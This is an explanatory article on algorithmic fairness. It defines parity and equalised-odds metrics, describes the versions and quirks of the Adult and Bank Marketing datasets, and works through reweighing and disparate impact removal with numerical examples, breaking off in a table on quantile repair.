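# Comparing fairness interventions for classifiers on the Adult and Bank Marketing datasets

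## Protected groups, prediction errors and fairness metrics

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how automated predictions about people differ between social groups, and how to reduce the differences. Most of its experiments concern classifiers, programs that learn from past records how to sort new ones into categories. A lender might train one on old loan files to predict who will repay. If the records show men earning more than women, a classifier trained on them will tend to predict high incomes for men more often. Researchers have proposed many ways of correcting this since the late 2000s.

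Four well-known fairness interventions are reweighing, disparate impact removal, learned fair representations and equalised odds post-processing. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests all four on two public datasets that are often used in this literature. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Bank Marketing holds records of a Portuguese bank's clients, and the task is to predict whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit.

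The best method depends partly on how one measures fairness. By 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had described at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) cite this count in *AI Fairness 360* as a reason for building AIF360, the Python toolkit on which Chen and colleagues later ran the four methods. Most published comparisons use only a handful of these definitions.

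### Classifiers and their errors

A binary classifier predicts one of two labels. The favourable label is the outcome considered good for the person concerned, which is an income above $50,000 in Adult and subscribing to the deposit in Bank Marketing. The term fits Bank Marketing less well because the client may not be the one who gains. Many classifiers first compute a score that rises with the estimated chance of the favourable label, then predict that label if the score is above a threshold.

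The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which researchers compare groups. They call the group with a historical advantage privileged and the other unprivileged. Chen and colleagues report that in Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, which means earning above $50,000. These percentages are the two groups' base rates.

The two kinds of mistake a classifier can make about these 200 people are measured by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual high earners for whom the classifier predicts a high income. The false positive rate is the share of actual low earners for whom it wrongly predicts a high income. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right.

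When one label is rare, a classifier can have high accuracy without ever predicting it. A classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 69 men and 89 women, so its accuracy is 158 out of 200, or 0.79, even though it misses all 42 high earners. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) calls the same quantity balanced classification rate. The always-no classifier gets every low earner right and every high earner wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than random guessing. Any scoring classifier becomes an always-no classifier once the threshold rises above its highest score.

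### The metrics

A person's true label is $Y$ and the predicted label is $\hat{Y}$, with 1 as the favourable label. $A=0$ denotes the unprivileged group, here women, and $A=1$ denotes the privileged group, here men.

The statistical parity difference compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The disparate impact ratio divides the same two shares:

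$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)}$$

Parity holds when the difference is 0, which is the same as a ratio of 1. Neither formula uses the true label $Y$, so even a perfect classifier can fail parity. If it gives the positive label to exactly the 31 men and 11 women who earn above $50,000, its parity gap is 0.20 (with the sign, 0.11 − 0.31 = −0.20) and its impact ratio is 0.11/0.31, about 0.35. Many papers call a ratio above 0.8 fair, after the "four-fifths rule". *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to another Python toolkit, Fairlearn, argues that the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law, where a ratio below 0.8 is only preliminary evidence of discrimination.

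Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, hold it against parity that it rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. They proposed to compare error rates instead. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, with the group as a subscript. The equal opportunity difference is the gap among people who truly have the favourable label:

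$$TPR_0 - TPR_1 = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Equalised odds is a stricter condition, $TPR_0 = TPR_1$ and $FPR_0 = FPR_1$ together. The average odds difference measures the distance from it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|FPR_0 - FPR_1| + |TPR_0 - TPR_1|\right)$$

Finally, the error rate difference compares the share of wrong predictions of either kind:

$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid A=1)$$

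When it is zero, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) and some other papers speak of accuracy parity.

All of these metrics can be computed from eight counts, the number of men and the number of women with each combination of true and predicted label. They don't use a person's job, schooling or age, or any information about how the classifier reached its prediction. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious".

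### Three classifiers on the same 200 people

The perfect classifier and the always-no classifier are useful test cases, and a third helps to show how many mistakes parity requires. This classifier must give the favourable prediction to equal numbers of men and women, and otherwise makes as few mistakes as it can. It could pick 21 of the 31 high-earning men, all 11 high-earning women and 10 women who earn less. It would then make 20 mistakes, by missing 10 high-earning men and wrongly picking 10 women. No classifier that picks equal numbers can make fewer, because there are 20 more high-earning men than high-earning women.

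| | Perfect | Always no | 21 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.35 | undefined (0/0) | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0 | +0.32 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Error rate difference | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The always-no classifier has no gap in parity, opportunity or odds. Only its error rate differs between the groups, at 31% for men and 11% for women, because a larger share of men had a high income and the classifier misses all of them. In a table that listed only parity and odds, this useless model would tie with a perfect classifier on odds and beat it on parity. Fairness metrics therefore mean little without a performance metric beside them, and on data like these balanced accuracy is more informative than accuracy.

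Equalised odds makes accuracy equal across groups among high earners and among low earners taken separately, but not necessarily over everyone. The always-no classifier satisfies equalised odds because its true and false positive rates are zero for both sexes, yet it is correct for 89% of women and 69% of men. The remark by Hardt and colleagues that equalised odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups therefore holds only within each income class.

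Could a good classifier satisfy both parity and equalised odds? Not here. A group with base rate $b$ receives the favourable prediction at the rate $b \cdot TPR + (1-b) \cdot FPR$. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the parity difference works out at

$$(0.11 - 0.31) \times (TPR - FPR)$$

which is zero only if TPR equals FPR. Such a classifier picks out low earners as readily as high earners, and its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5. With unequal base rates, then, only an uninformative classifier meets both conditions in full, and even meeting both does not settle the matter. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024), which judges fairness by the utility people get from predictions, finds parity and equalised odds together insufficient to conclude that a classifier is fair.

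The choice between demographic parity and equalised odds depends on how far one trusts the labels. If women in 1994 earned less because employers discriminated against them, a classifier that predicts their incomes perfectly reproduces the effects of that discrimination and still satisfies equalised odds. Fairlearn recommends parity for roughly this situation. But Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could satisfy parity while accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. Chen and colleagues agree that unequal acceptance rates are legitimate in some settings, but they use the parity difference because they are testing whether the methods work, and that does not depend on whether the original gap was justified.

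Real classifiers fall between these extremes. Friedler and colleagues found that many of the metrics tend to move together in practice, but the definitions do not guarantee this. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports conflicting fairness assessments of the same model on the same dataset, and assessments that change with the threshold.

### Signs, averages and names

Papers that use the same metric often report different values for it. Bellamy and colleagues keep the sign and subtract the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so a negative value means the privileged group has an advantage. For sex, Adult's own labels give −0.1974. Friedler and colleagues also keep the sign, so that a skew towards either group stays visible, but they shift the scale so that perfect parity is 1. The perfect classifier above would score 0.80 on this scale. Chen and colleagues report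 absolute values, as does *FairlyUncertain* (2024) for most of its metrics.

The absolute value of a gap does not show which group has the advantage, so it stays the same if an intervention moves the gap from −0.05 to +0.05. Auditors may care a good deal about the direction. *Access Denied* (2025), for example, uses the sign of the average odds difference to tell whether Black people would be the ones to miss out on support with health coverage. Signed values show the direction but can cancel when averaged, so two runs at −0.05 and +0.05 have a mean of zero.

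With the average odds difference, gaps can cancel within a single result. If a classifier is right about all 100 women and wrong about all 100 men, the TPR gap is +1 and the FPR gap is −1. AIF360's signed formula averages these to 0, which indicates equality of odds according to the documentation. With absolute values, the same classifier scores 1, the worst possible result. A user raised the problem on AIF360's *Issues* page in April 2024. The toolkit also offers the absolute version as "average odds error". Below, "average odds difference" means the absolute version unless otherwise stated.

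There are other ways to reduce equalised odds to one number. For the classifier that picks 21 of each, the TPR gap is 0.32 and the FPR gap is 0.11. Chen and colleagues would average them and report 0.22. Fairlearn takes the larger, 0.32, as does *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a recent study of fairness audits. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) adds them to get 0.43 and labels the sum EOD, the abbreviation that Chen and colleagues use for the equal opportunity difference. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) called the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent", and they still vary between papers. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the formulas match.

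### Where a method can intervene

Deleting the column that records sex seldom removes a gap between men and women, because other columns carry much of the same information and a classifier can reconstruct sex from them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which unfairness stayed at a similar level after the deletion. Researchers have therefore looked for stronger remedies at three stages of making a classifier.

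Pre-processing changes the training data. Reweighing does this by giving some records more weight, and disparate impact removal does it by editing the values of the features, the columns the classifier uses to make predictions. In-processing changes the learning procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for discrimination to the quantity the algorithm minimises. Post-processing, which includes equalised odds post-processing, changes only the trained classifier's predictions. Learned fair representations usually counts as pre-processing because it replaces the original features with new ones, though Friedler and colleagues describe it as a mixture of pre-processing and a change to the algorithm.

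The choice of intervention often depends on access to the data and the model. Bellamy and colleagues observe that post-processing is the only option for someone who buys a finished model and cannot retrain it. Someone who controls the data can pre-process it and then train any base model, such as logistic regression, on the result.

### Splits, folds and seeds

A classifier can do well on the records it learned from by fitting their quirks, so researchers test it on records it hasn't seen. They randomly split the dataset into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, on which they compute accuracy and the fairness metrics. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in the split, and any in training, so that other researchers can repeat them.

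Results from a single split may be due to chance, so the larger studies repeat their experiments on several splits. Chen and colleagues applied each method 50 times, each time with a new random split into 70% training and 30% test data. Friedler and colleagues used ten splits, with two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. Bellamy and colleagues used 25 splits and set aside a further 20% of the records as a validation set to find the threshold with the best balanced accuracy.

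In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher instead divides the dataset once into k parts of roughly equal size, called folds, and trains k times, each time holding out a different fold for testing. With five folds, each round trains on 80% of the records and tests on the rest. Every record is tested exactly once, whereas repeated random splits test some records many times and others only a few. Both procedures produce a set of values for each metric, and researchers use the spread of those values to judge whether a small difference between two methods is more than chance.

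## The Adult and Bank Marketing datasets

Adult and Bank Marketing both come from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. Neither was collected to study fairness. Each exists in several versions, and common software changes the rows and groups before training, so two papers that name the same dataset may report results on different tasks.

### What the records contain

Barry Becker extracted Adult from US census data, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996). He kept people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income above $100. The dataset has 48,842 rows, each describing one person by 14 features, including education, occupation, weekly hours, age, race and sex.

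UCI gives Adult's source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean any of several products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to the Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a household survey by the Census Bureau. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, probably because they could not reproduce one of Becker's filters.

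Researchers first used Adult to compare the accuracy of algorithms. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* lists error rates for 16 early algorithms, from 14.05% to 21.42%. Always predicting a low income gives an error rate of about 24%, so the weakest algorithm improved on that by less than three percentage points. Ding and colleagues date the first fairness paper on Adult to 2009 and count more than 300 by 2021. Adult appealed to fairness researchers partly because it has columns for sex, race and age.

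*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Adult contains 32,650 men and 16,192 women. The base rates are 31% for men and 11% for women, as in the earlier examples. Deleting the sex column achieves little because the "relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

Bank Marketing records a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns to sell term deposits, which pay interest on savings locked up for a fixed period. The features cover the client (age, job, marital status, education, loans) and the campaign, such as the number of calls and the month of the last one. Sérgio Moro, Paulo Cortez and Paulo Rita donated the data in 2012 and published the main study of it, *A data-driven approach to predict the success of bank telemarketing*, in 2014. That study used a private dataset with richer features than the public files,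 according to *Bank Marketing Data Dictionary*, a guide for a class assignment.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) offers two full files and a 10% sample of each. The newer file covers May 2008 to November 2010. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) lists five economic indicators, such as consumer confidence, among that file's features. The older file lacks these indicators but includes the client's account balance.

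### Versions and missing values

| Version | Rows | Features | Favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, training file only | 32,561 | 14 | about 24% |
| Adult, all rows | 48,842 | 14 | 23.9% |
| Adult, complete rows | 45,222 | 14 | 24.8% |
| Bank Marketing, older file | 45,211 | 16 | 11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, newer file | 41,188 | 20 | 11.3% |
| Bank Marketing, newer file, complete rows | 30,488 | 20 | 12.7% |

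Adult comes randomly split into two thirds for training and one third for testing, according to a copy of its notes at the University of Amsterdam. Some sites list the training file as a separate dataset, as MaRDI Portal does with *adult-census* (2014). Chen and colleagues used the 45,222 complete rows of Adult and the 30,488 complete rows of Bank Marketing.

Dropping incomplete rows changes who is in the data. In Adult, 3,620 rows are missing a value, mostly for occupation or type of employer. Dropping them raises the share of high earners from 23.93% to 24.78%, because only about 13% of the people in those rows had a high income.

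Dropping rows with missing values has a larger effect in Bank Marketing. UCI's summary lists no missing values because the files contain the word "unknown" as an ordinary category. AIF360 treats "unknown" as missing, and dropping those rows removes 10,700 of the 41,188, more than a quarter. About 7% of the removed clients had subscribed, compared with 12.7% of those who remain. Training a classifier only on the complete rows therefore excludes many of the clients least likely to subscribe.

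### Race in two groups

Adult has five racial categories: White, Black, Asian and Pacific Islander, American Indian and Eskimo, and Other. By default AIF360 merges the last four into "Non-white". Le Quy and colleagues do the same and count 38,903 white people and 6,319 others among the complete rows.

Most of the methods need two groups to compare, and the merger provides them, but metrics computed on the merged groups can hide a failure. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of favourable predictions for Asian people but leaves the rate for Black people unchanged. The combined rate rises and the measured gap to white people shrinks, although Black people have gained nothing.

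### The age cut in Bank Marketing

Bank Marketing has no column for sex or race. Most fairness studies therefore compare clients by age, and some by marital status. Because age is numeric, it has to be divided into groups, and studies use different cutoffs.

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) splits the 30,488 complete rows at age 25. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) uses all 41,188 rows and compares people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. Franks and Miroshnikov use the same file but put 60-year-olds in the group with the younger and older people. Le Quy and colleagues keep 60-year-olds in the middle group and use the older file.

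| Larger group | Rows | Smaller group | Base rate, smaller group | Base rate, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 30,488 | about 900 (3%) | about 23% | about 12% |
| 25 to 60 | 41,188 | 1,978 (4.8%) | 33.9% | 10.1% |
| 25 to 59 | 41,188 | 2,261 (5.5%) | not reported | not reported |
| 25 to 60 | 45,211 | 1,997 (4.4%) | not reported | not reported |

The figures for the cut at 25 are approximate because they combine rounded percentages for two parts of the year. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* swaps its two group labels, reporting 1,978 people aged 25 to 60 and 39,210 outside that range. The counts in the other papers show that the larger number belongs to the group aged 25 to 60.

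The gap in base rates depends on how age is cut. It is about 11 percentage points with a cut at 25 and 24 points with the 25-to-60 cut. Le Quy and colleagues nevertheless found no link between age and subscription when they fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which. Their procedure favours simple diagrams, and a group of 4% may be too small for it to add a link.

In both cases with known base rates, the smaller group subscribes more often, so the group that AIF360 treats as unprivileged has the higher share of favourable labels. To reach parity, a method must predict fewer subscriptions for unprivileged clients or more for privileged ones, the reverse of what it does on Adult. The absolute values that Chen and colleagues report don't show this reversal.

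AIF360 has changed its default privileged group from everyone aged 25 or over, in its older documentation, to people aged 25 to 59, in its newer documentation. The newer documentation cites Le Quy and colleagues for this range, although their middle group includes 60-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues loaded their data through AIF360, probably with the older default, since the newer one cites a journal article from 2022. If so, each of their test sets contained around 260 people under 25, of whom about 60 had subscribed. The true positive rate for young clients is calculated from those 60 people, so changing the prediction for one of them moves it by more than 1.5 percentage points.

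### The length of the call

The Bank Marketing feature "duration" gives the length of the last call in seconds. The dataset's documentation, which R Documentation's *bank* reproduces, states that the duration is unknown before the call and that the client's answer is known by the end of it. It recommends using the feature only for benchmarks and discarding it for a realistic model.

Duration is also a very strong predictor. Le Quy and colleagues found that 98.5% of clients whose call lasted under two minutes did not subscribe, while 48.4% of those whose call lasted more than ten minutes did. Clients who agree to subscribe stay on the line to arrange it, so duration partly reveals the result of the call. The accuracy of a classifier that uses duration therefore overstates what a bank could achieve when deciding whom to call.

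The treatment of duration also varies, even within AIF360. The older AIF360 loader that divides clients at age 25 drops no features, so Chen and colleagues probably trained with duration. AIF360's other loader removes it by default. Franks and Miroshnikov kept it in 2025. Including duration may matter less for a comparison of interventions than for a bank, because all the methods can use it. But the trade-off between accuracy and fairness could look different without the best predictor, and results with and without duration should not be ranked together.

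### What a gap means in each dataset

Classifying a row of Adult has no effect on anyone. A high-income prediction is favourable only if we assume a use for it, such as a lender approving people with high predicted incomes. For some other uses, the low-income prediction would be the favourable one. Chen and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people with low incomes.

Reversing the labels does not change the absolute parity difference, the average odds difference or the absolute error rate difference. It does change the disparate impact ratio. For the perfect classifier in the earlier example, the ratio goes from 0.35 to 0.89/0.69, or 1.29, so women now have the advantage. The equal opportunity difference also changes, because it then compares how well the classifier recognises low earners in each group.

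The obvious use of a prediction in Bank Marketing is to choose whom to call. Whether a call benefits the client is debatable. Some clients may be glad to hear of a good interest rate, but others will find the call a nuisance or agree to lock up money that they later need. According to Le Quy and colleagues, the bank called clients up to 63 times in a single campaign.

If a call is an opportunity, the gap in true positive rates is the natural measure, because it compares the share of willing buyers in each age group who would hear of the offer. If a call is a burden, the false positive rates matter more, because they show how often the bank would call people in each group who don't want the offer. Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, whereas demographic parity requires only that the bank call both age groups at the same rate, even though one is two or three times as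 likely to buy.

Despite these doubts, the datasets can still be used to test fairness interventions, but rankings based on them support only limited conclusions. For example, the method that reduces the gap most on Bank Marketing does not necessarily benefit any client.

### The $50,000 threshold

Ding and colleagues mainly criticize Adult's label, which is whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women.

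Classifiers seem to work best for the disadvantaged groups. A logistic regression on Adult reached 85% accuracy overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Ding and colleagues call this unusual, since models often do worse on such groups. Most of that accuracy requires no skill, since a classifier that always predicts "no" does almost as well on women.

On a reconstruction of Adult, a boosted decision tree model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones. Black people therefore had a lower true positive rate in this experiment, although they had fewer errors overall in the other one. One would expect this combination when a group contains few high earners.

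Ding and colleagues used the exact incomes in the reconstruction to repeat the experiment at thresholds from about $6,000 to $70,000. They applied three interventions aimed at parity, including learned fair representations and a post-processing method from Hardt and colleagues. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. The side effects on equal opportunity also varied with the threshold. At high thresholds, the methods were hard to compare because the small number of high earners made the true positive rates uncertain.

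One weakness of this experiment is that Ding and colleagues tuned learned fair representations at $50,000 and kept those settings for every other threshold, so some of the changes in that method's results may reflect poor tuning. That does not explain the pattern for the other two interventions, which had no such tuning. For a ranking, the important finding is that parity appears to require a smaller loss of accuracy on the usual version of Adult than it would with a threshold near the median income.

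### Replacement data

Ding and colleagues built five new tasks from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Their Python package, folktables, provides each task for all 50 states and Puerto Rico and for every year from 2014 to 2018.

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Rows, 2018 | Accuracy, always the commoner label | Accuracy, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
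| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome is the direct substitute for Adult. It keeps the $50,000 threshold, but incomes had risen by 2018 and 37% of people were above it. The package also offers other cut-offs.

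In the new data, the effects of the methods varied by state. Enforcing parity by post-processing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and close to 5% in others. Learned fair representations reduced the parity gap by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. A method's result on Adult also comes from a single sample, and could vary by similar amounts on other samples.

The difference in true positive rate between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points on the 1994 reconstruction and 14.8 on ACSIncome, which is newer and has more than 30 times as many rows. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the new tasks use only US data. None of these tasks resembles Bank Marketing.

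### Why researchers still use Adult

The best argument for using Adult is that researchers have tested methods on it for more than a decade. Someone who tests a new method only on ACSIncome has to rerun every older method to compare them. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets, so there are often few other results to compare. Adult also comes from a more reliable source than many benchmarks, since the Census Bureau invests heavily in its surveys.

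Results from papers that use the same dataset are comparable only if the papers also used the same rows, groups and features. For Adult, a result on 48,842 rows and one on 45,222 rows use mostly, but not entirely, the same data. Bank Marketing results are even harder to compare because papers may differ in the age cutoff that defines the groups and in whether they include the duration feature.

Some researchers now test on both Adult and its replacement data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult because it is one of three de facto benchmarks, and adds three tasks from the replacement data because of Adult's known problems. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) object to the field's continued reliance on a few datasets with contrived tasks and noisy records, and offer a corpus of 44 datasets instead. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) tested their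 method on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, another standard benchmark, which contains US criminal justice records.

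## Reweighing and disparate impact removal

Reweighing and disparate impact removal are both pre-processing methods, and neither changes anyone's label.

### The weights

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe reweighing for data with two groups and two labels. They start from the share of people one would expect in each combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. Let $P(s)$ be the share of people in group $s$ and $P(y)$ the share with label $y$. Independence would put a share $P(s)P(y)$ in the combination, whereas the actual share is $P(s,y)$. The weight is the expected share divided by the actual one:

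$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

The second form follows because $P(s,y) = P(s)\,P(y \mid s)$. It needs only the base rates, which in the complete rows of Adult are 24.8% overall, about 31% for men and about 11% for women. A high-earning woman therefore gets a weight of 0.248/0.11, or about 2.25, and a woman who earns less gets 0.752/0.89, or about 0.84. Per 1,000 people, the weights work out as follows:

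| | People | Weight | Weighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 34 | 2.25 | 77 |
| High-earning men | 214 | 0.80 | 171 |
| Other women | 276 | 0.84 | 233 |
| Other men | 476 | 1.09 | 519 |

After reweighing, the 310 women still have a total weight of 310, but high earners now account for 77 of it, or 24.8%. Among the 690 men, high earners account for 171 of the total weight, also 24.8%.

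This holds for any data of this kind. The weighted share of a combination is its actual share times its weight:

$$P(s,y) \times \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)} = P(s)\,P(y)$$

That is the definition of independence, so group and label are unrelated in the weighted data. Summing the shares over both labels gives $P(s)$, and summing them over both groups gives $P(y)$, so the weights preserve the group sizes and the overall base rate. The formula fails only if some combination of group and label has no people in it, because it then divides by zero.

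Most learning algorithms minimise the total error over the training records, and reweighing multiplies each record's contribution to that total by its weight. In Adult, misclassifying a high-earning woman then adds 2.8 times as much to the total as misclassifying a high-earning man. For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders propose duplicating and dropping records at random until the four combinations reach their expected sizes.

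On Bank Marketing, the weights work in the opposite direction. With the age cut at 25, about 23% of the younger clients subscribed, compared with 12.7% of all clients in the complete rows, so a young subscriber gets a weight of about 0.55 and a young client who declined gets about 1.13. Older clients make up 97% of the data, so their subscription rate is close to the overall rate. Their weights therefore stay within about 3% of 1, and nearly all of the adjustment falls on about 900 younger clients.

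### Why the predictions can still differ

Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on the weighted data is "likely" to discriminate less. The proof above concerns the group and the label, but a classifier predicts from the features. Every high-earning woman gets the same weight, whatever her job or schooling, so men and women with the same label differ in their features as much as they did before reweighing.

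Suppose a classifier's only input is whether someone is a manager, and that 80% of high-earning men, 40% of high-earning women and 10% of low earners of either sex are managers. With the numbers in the table, 71% of managers and 9% of non-managers then have a high income. After reweighing, the figures are 69% and 11%. In both cases the most accurate rule is to predict a high income for managers and a low one for everyone else, so reweighing doesn't change the predictions. The rule predicts a high income for about 32% of the men and 13% of the women, a parity difference of −0.18.

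The weights also don't matter if a classifier labels every training record correctly, because it has no errors to weight. If it also labels every new person correctly, its parity difference on unweighted test data is the original −0.20. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training record also ignores the weights, except to break ties.

Reweighing works when the classifier relies on sex itself. A model trained only on sex would estimate a 31% chance of a high income for each man and 11% for each woman. Trained on the weighted data, it would estimate 24.8% for both. Reweighing should therefore remove the part of the gap that comes from sex or close substitutes for it, and leave more of the part that comes from features such as occupation. *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing* (2021), which proposes a rival method, reports that reweighing reduced one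 measure of disparate impact from 0.6 to 0.3 for a logistic regression on Adult.

### Kamiran and Calders's experiments on Adult

Kamiran and Calders used all 48,842 rows of Adult, where the gap in base rates between men and women is 19.45 percentage points. They ran ten-fold cross-validation, changing only the training folds and testing on unmodified records. They pooled the predictions from all ten folds and computed one accuracy and one parity gap, so there is no measure of how much the results varied between folds. The base models were a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, all with default settings.

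Without any intervention, the decision tree had a parity gap of 16.48 points. Leaving out the sex column gave 16.65, slightly more.

The paper gives its reweighing results only as charts. According to the text, reweighing kept accuracy high but offered a worse trade-off than massaging, a method that changes some of the labels. The text gives exact figures for preferential sampling, which aims for the same four group sizes as reweighing but reaches them by duplicating and dropping the records that are hardest for a first model to classify. Preferential sampling reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. It reduced the gap of a seven-nearest-neighbours classifier from 17.93 to 0.11 points. Balancing the four groups can therefore reduce the gap substantially, but reweighing itself may have reduced it less.

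A loss of 1.75 points of accuracy is small compared with what a perfect classifier would lose. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a perfect classifier must keep the same number of favourable predictions, each point of parity gap it removes lowers its accuracy by at least $2p(1-p)$ points, where $p$ is the share of women. In the earlier example with equal numbers of men and women, the rate is 0.5, so closing a gap of 20 points lowers accuracy by 10 points, which matches the 20 mistakes in 200. In Adult, about a third of the people are women, so the rate is 0.44, and removing 13 points of gap would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by almost six points. An ordinary classifier can lose less accuracy by changing the predictions it is least sure of, many of which were wrong anyway. On Adult, Kamiran and Calders found that the first reductions in the gap lowered accuracy only a little and later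 ones lowered it more.

### The 80% rule and predicting the group

Disparate impact removal works on the features, because no classifier could treat men and women differently if their features did not differ, whatever the labels were. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, developed the method from a rule in US employment law.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that selected workers by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas. The company had not used race explicitly, but both requirements correlated strongly with it. Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later offered a numerical test, the four-fifths (or 80%) rule. A selection process fails if its disparate impact ratio is below 0.8, and Feldman and colleagues also count exactly 0.8 as a failure. They add that an employer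 can defend a failing ratio by arguing business necessity, and that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula".

Their main theoretical result connects this rule to how well one can guess a person's group. Let $\pi_0$ be the share of women that a classifier selects and $\pi_1$ the share of men. Now guess that everyone it selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. The guess is wrong for a share $\pi_0$ of the women and $1-\pi_1$ of the men. The balanced error rate, which is one minus balanced accuracy, averages the two:

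$$BER = \frac{\pi_0 + 1 - \pi_1}{2}$$

If the classifier fails the 80% rule, $\pi_1$ is at least $1.25\,\pi_0$, and therefore

$$BER \leq \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\pi_0}{8}$$

Random guessing has a balanced error rate of one half, so the decisions of a classifier that fails the rule contain some information about people's sex, and so must the features it uses. Conversely, anyone who can predict sex from the features this well can build a classifier that fails the rule by selecting everyone predicted to be a man.

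Adult's labels illustrate the first direction. With $\pi_0 = 0.11$ and $\pi_1 = 0.31$, guessing sex from income has a balanced error rate of 0.40. This is below the limit of 0.486, as it must be when the ratio is 0.35.

Feldman and colleagues turn the result into a test. They train an algorithm to predict the group from the features and declare the data safe if its balanced error rate stays above the limit. They tried this on Adult, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and the results of a firefighter promotion exam. The only datasets that passed the test but gave a ratio below 0.8 were very close to the threshold.

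The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the best possible algorithm makes the predictions, and a poor one may miss a pattern that exists. It also covers only classifiers that select at least a share $\pi_0$ of the unprivileged group. A classifier that selects fewer can break the rule with features that reveal even less about group membership. When favourable predictions are rare, the limit is so close to one half that features containing almost any information about group membership fail the test.

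### Quantile repair

If the features do reveal the group, the method edits them. For each numeric feature, it ranks people within their own group, finds the value at the same rank in every group, and replaces each person's value with the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In symbols, if $F_s(v)$ is the rank of value $v$ within group $s$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $F_A^{-1}(u)$ is the median across groups of the values at rank $u$, the repaired value is

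$$\bar{v} = F_A^{-1}(F_s(v))$$

The strength $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far each value $v$ moves toward its fully repaired value $\bar{v}$. The new value is $(1-\lambda)v + \lambda\bar{v}$, so $\lambda = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\lambda = 1$ repairs it fully. The table applies this to the weekly working hours of six invented people.

| | Hours | Rank within sex | Half repair ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Full repair ($\lambda = 1$) |
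|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 1 | 24 | 28 |
| Beth | 30 | 2 | 33.5 | 37 |
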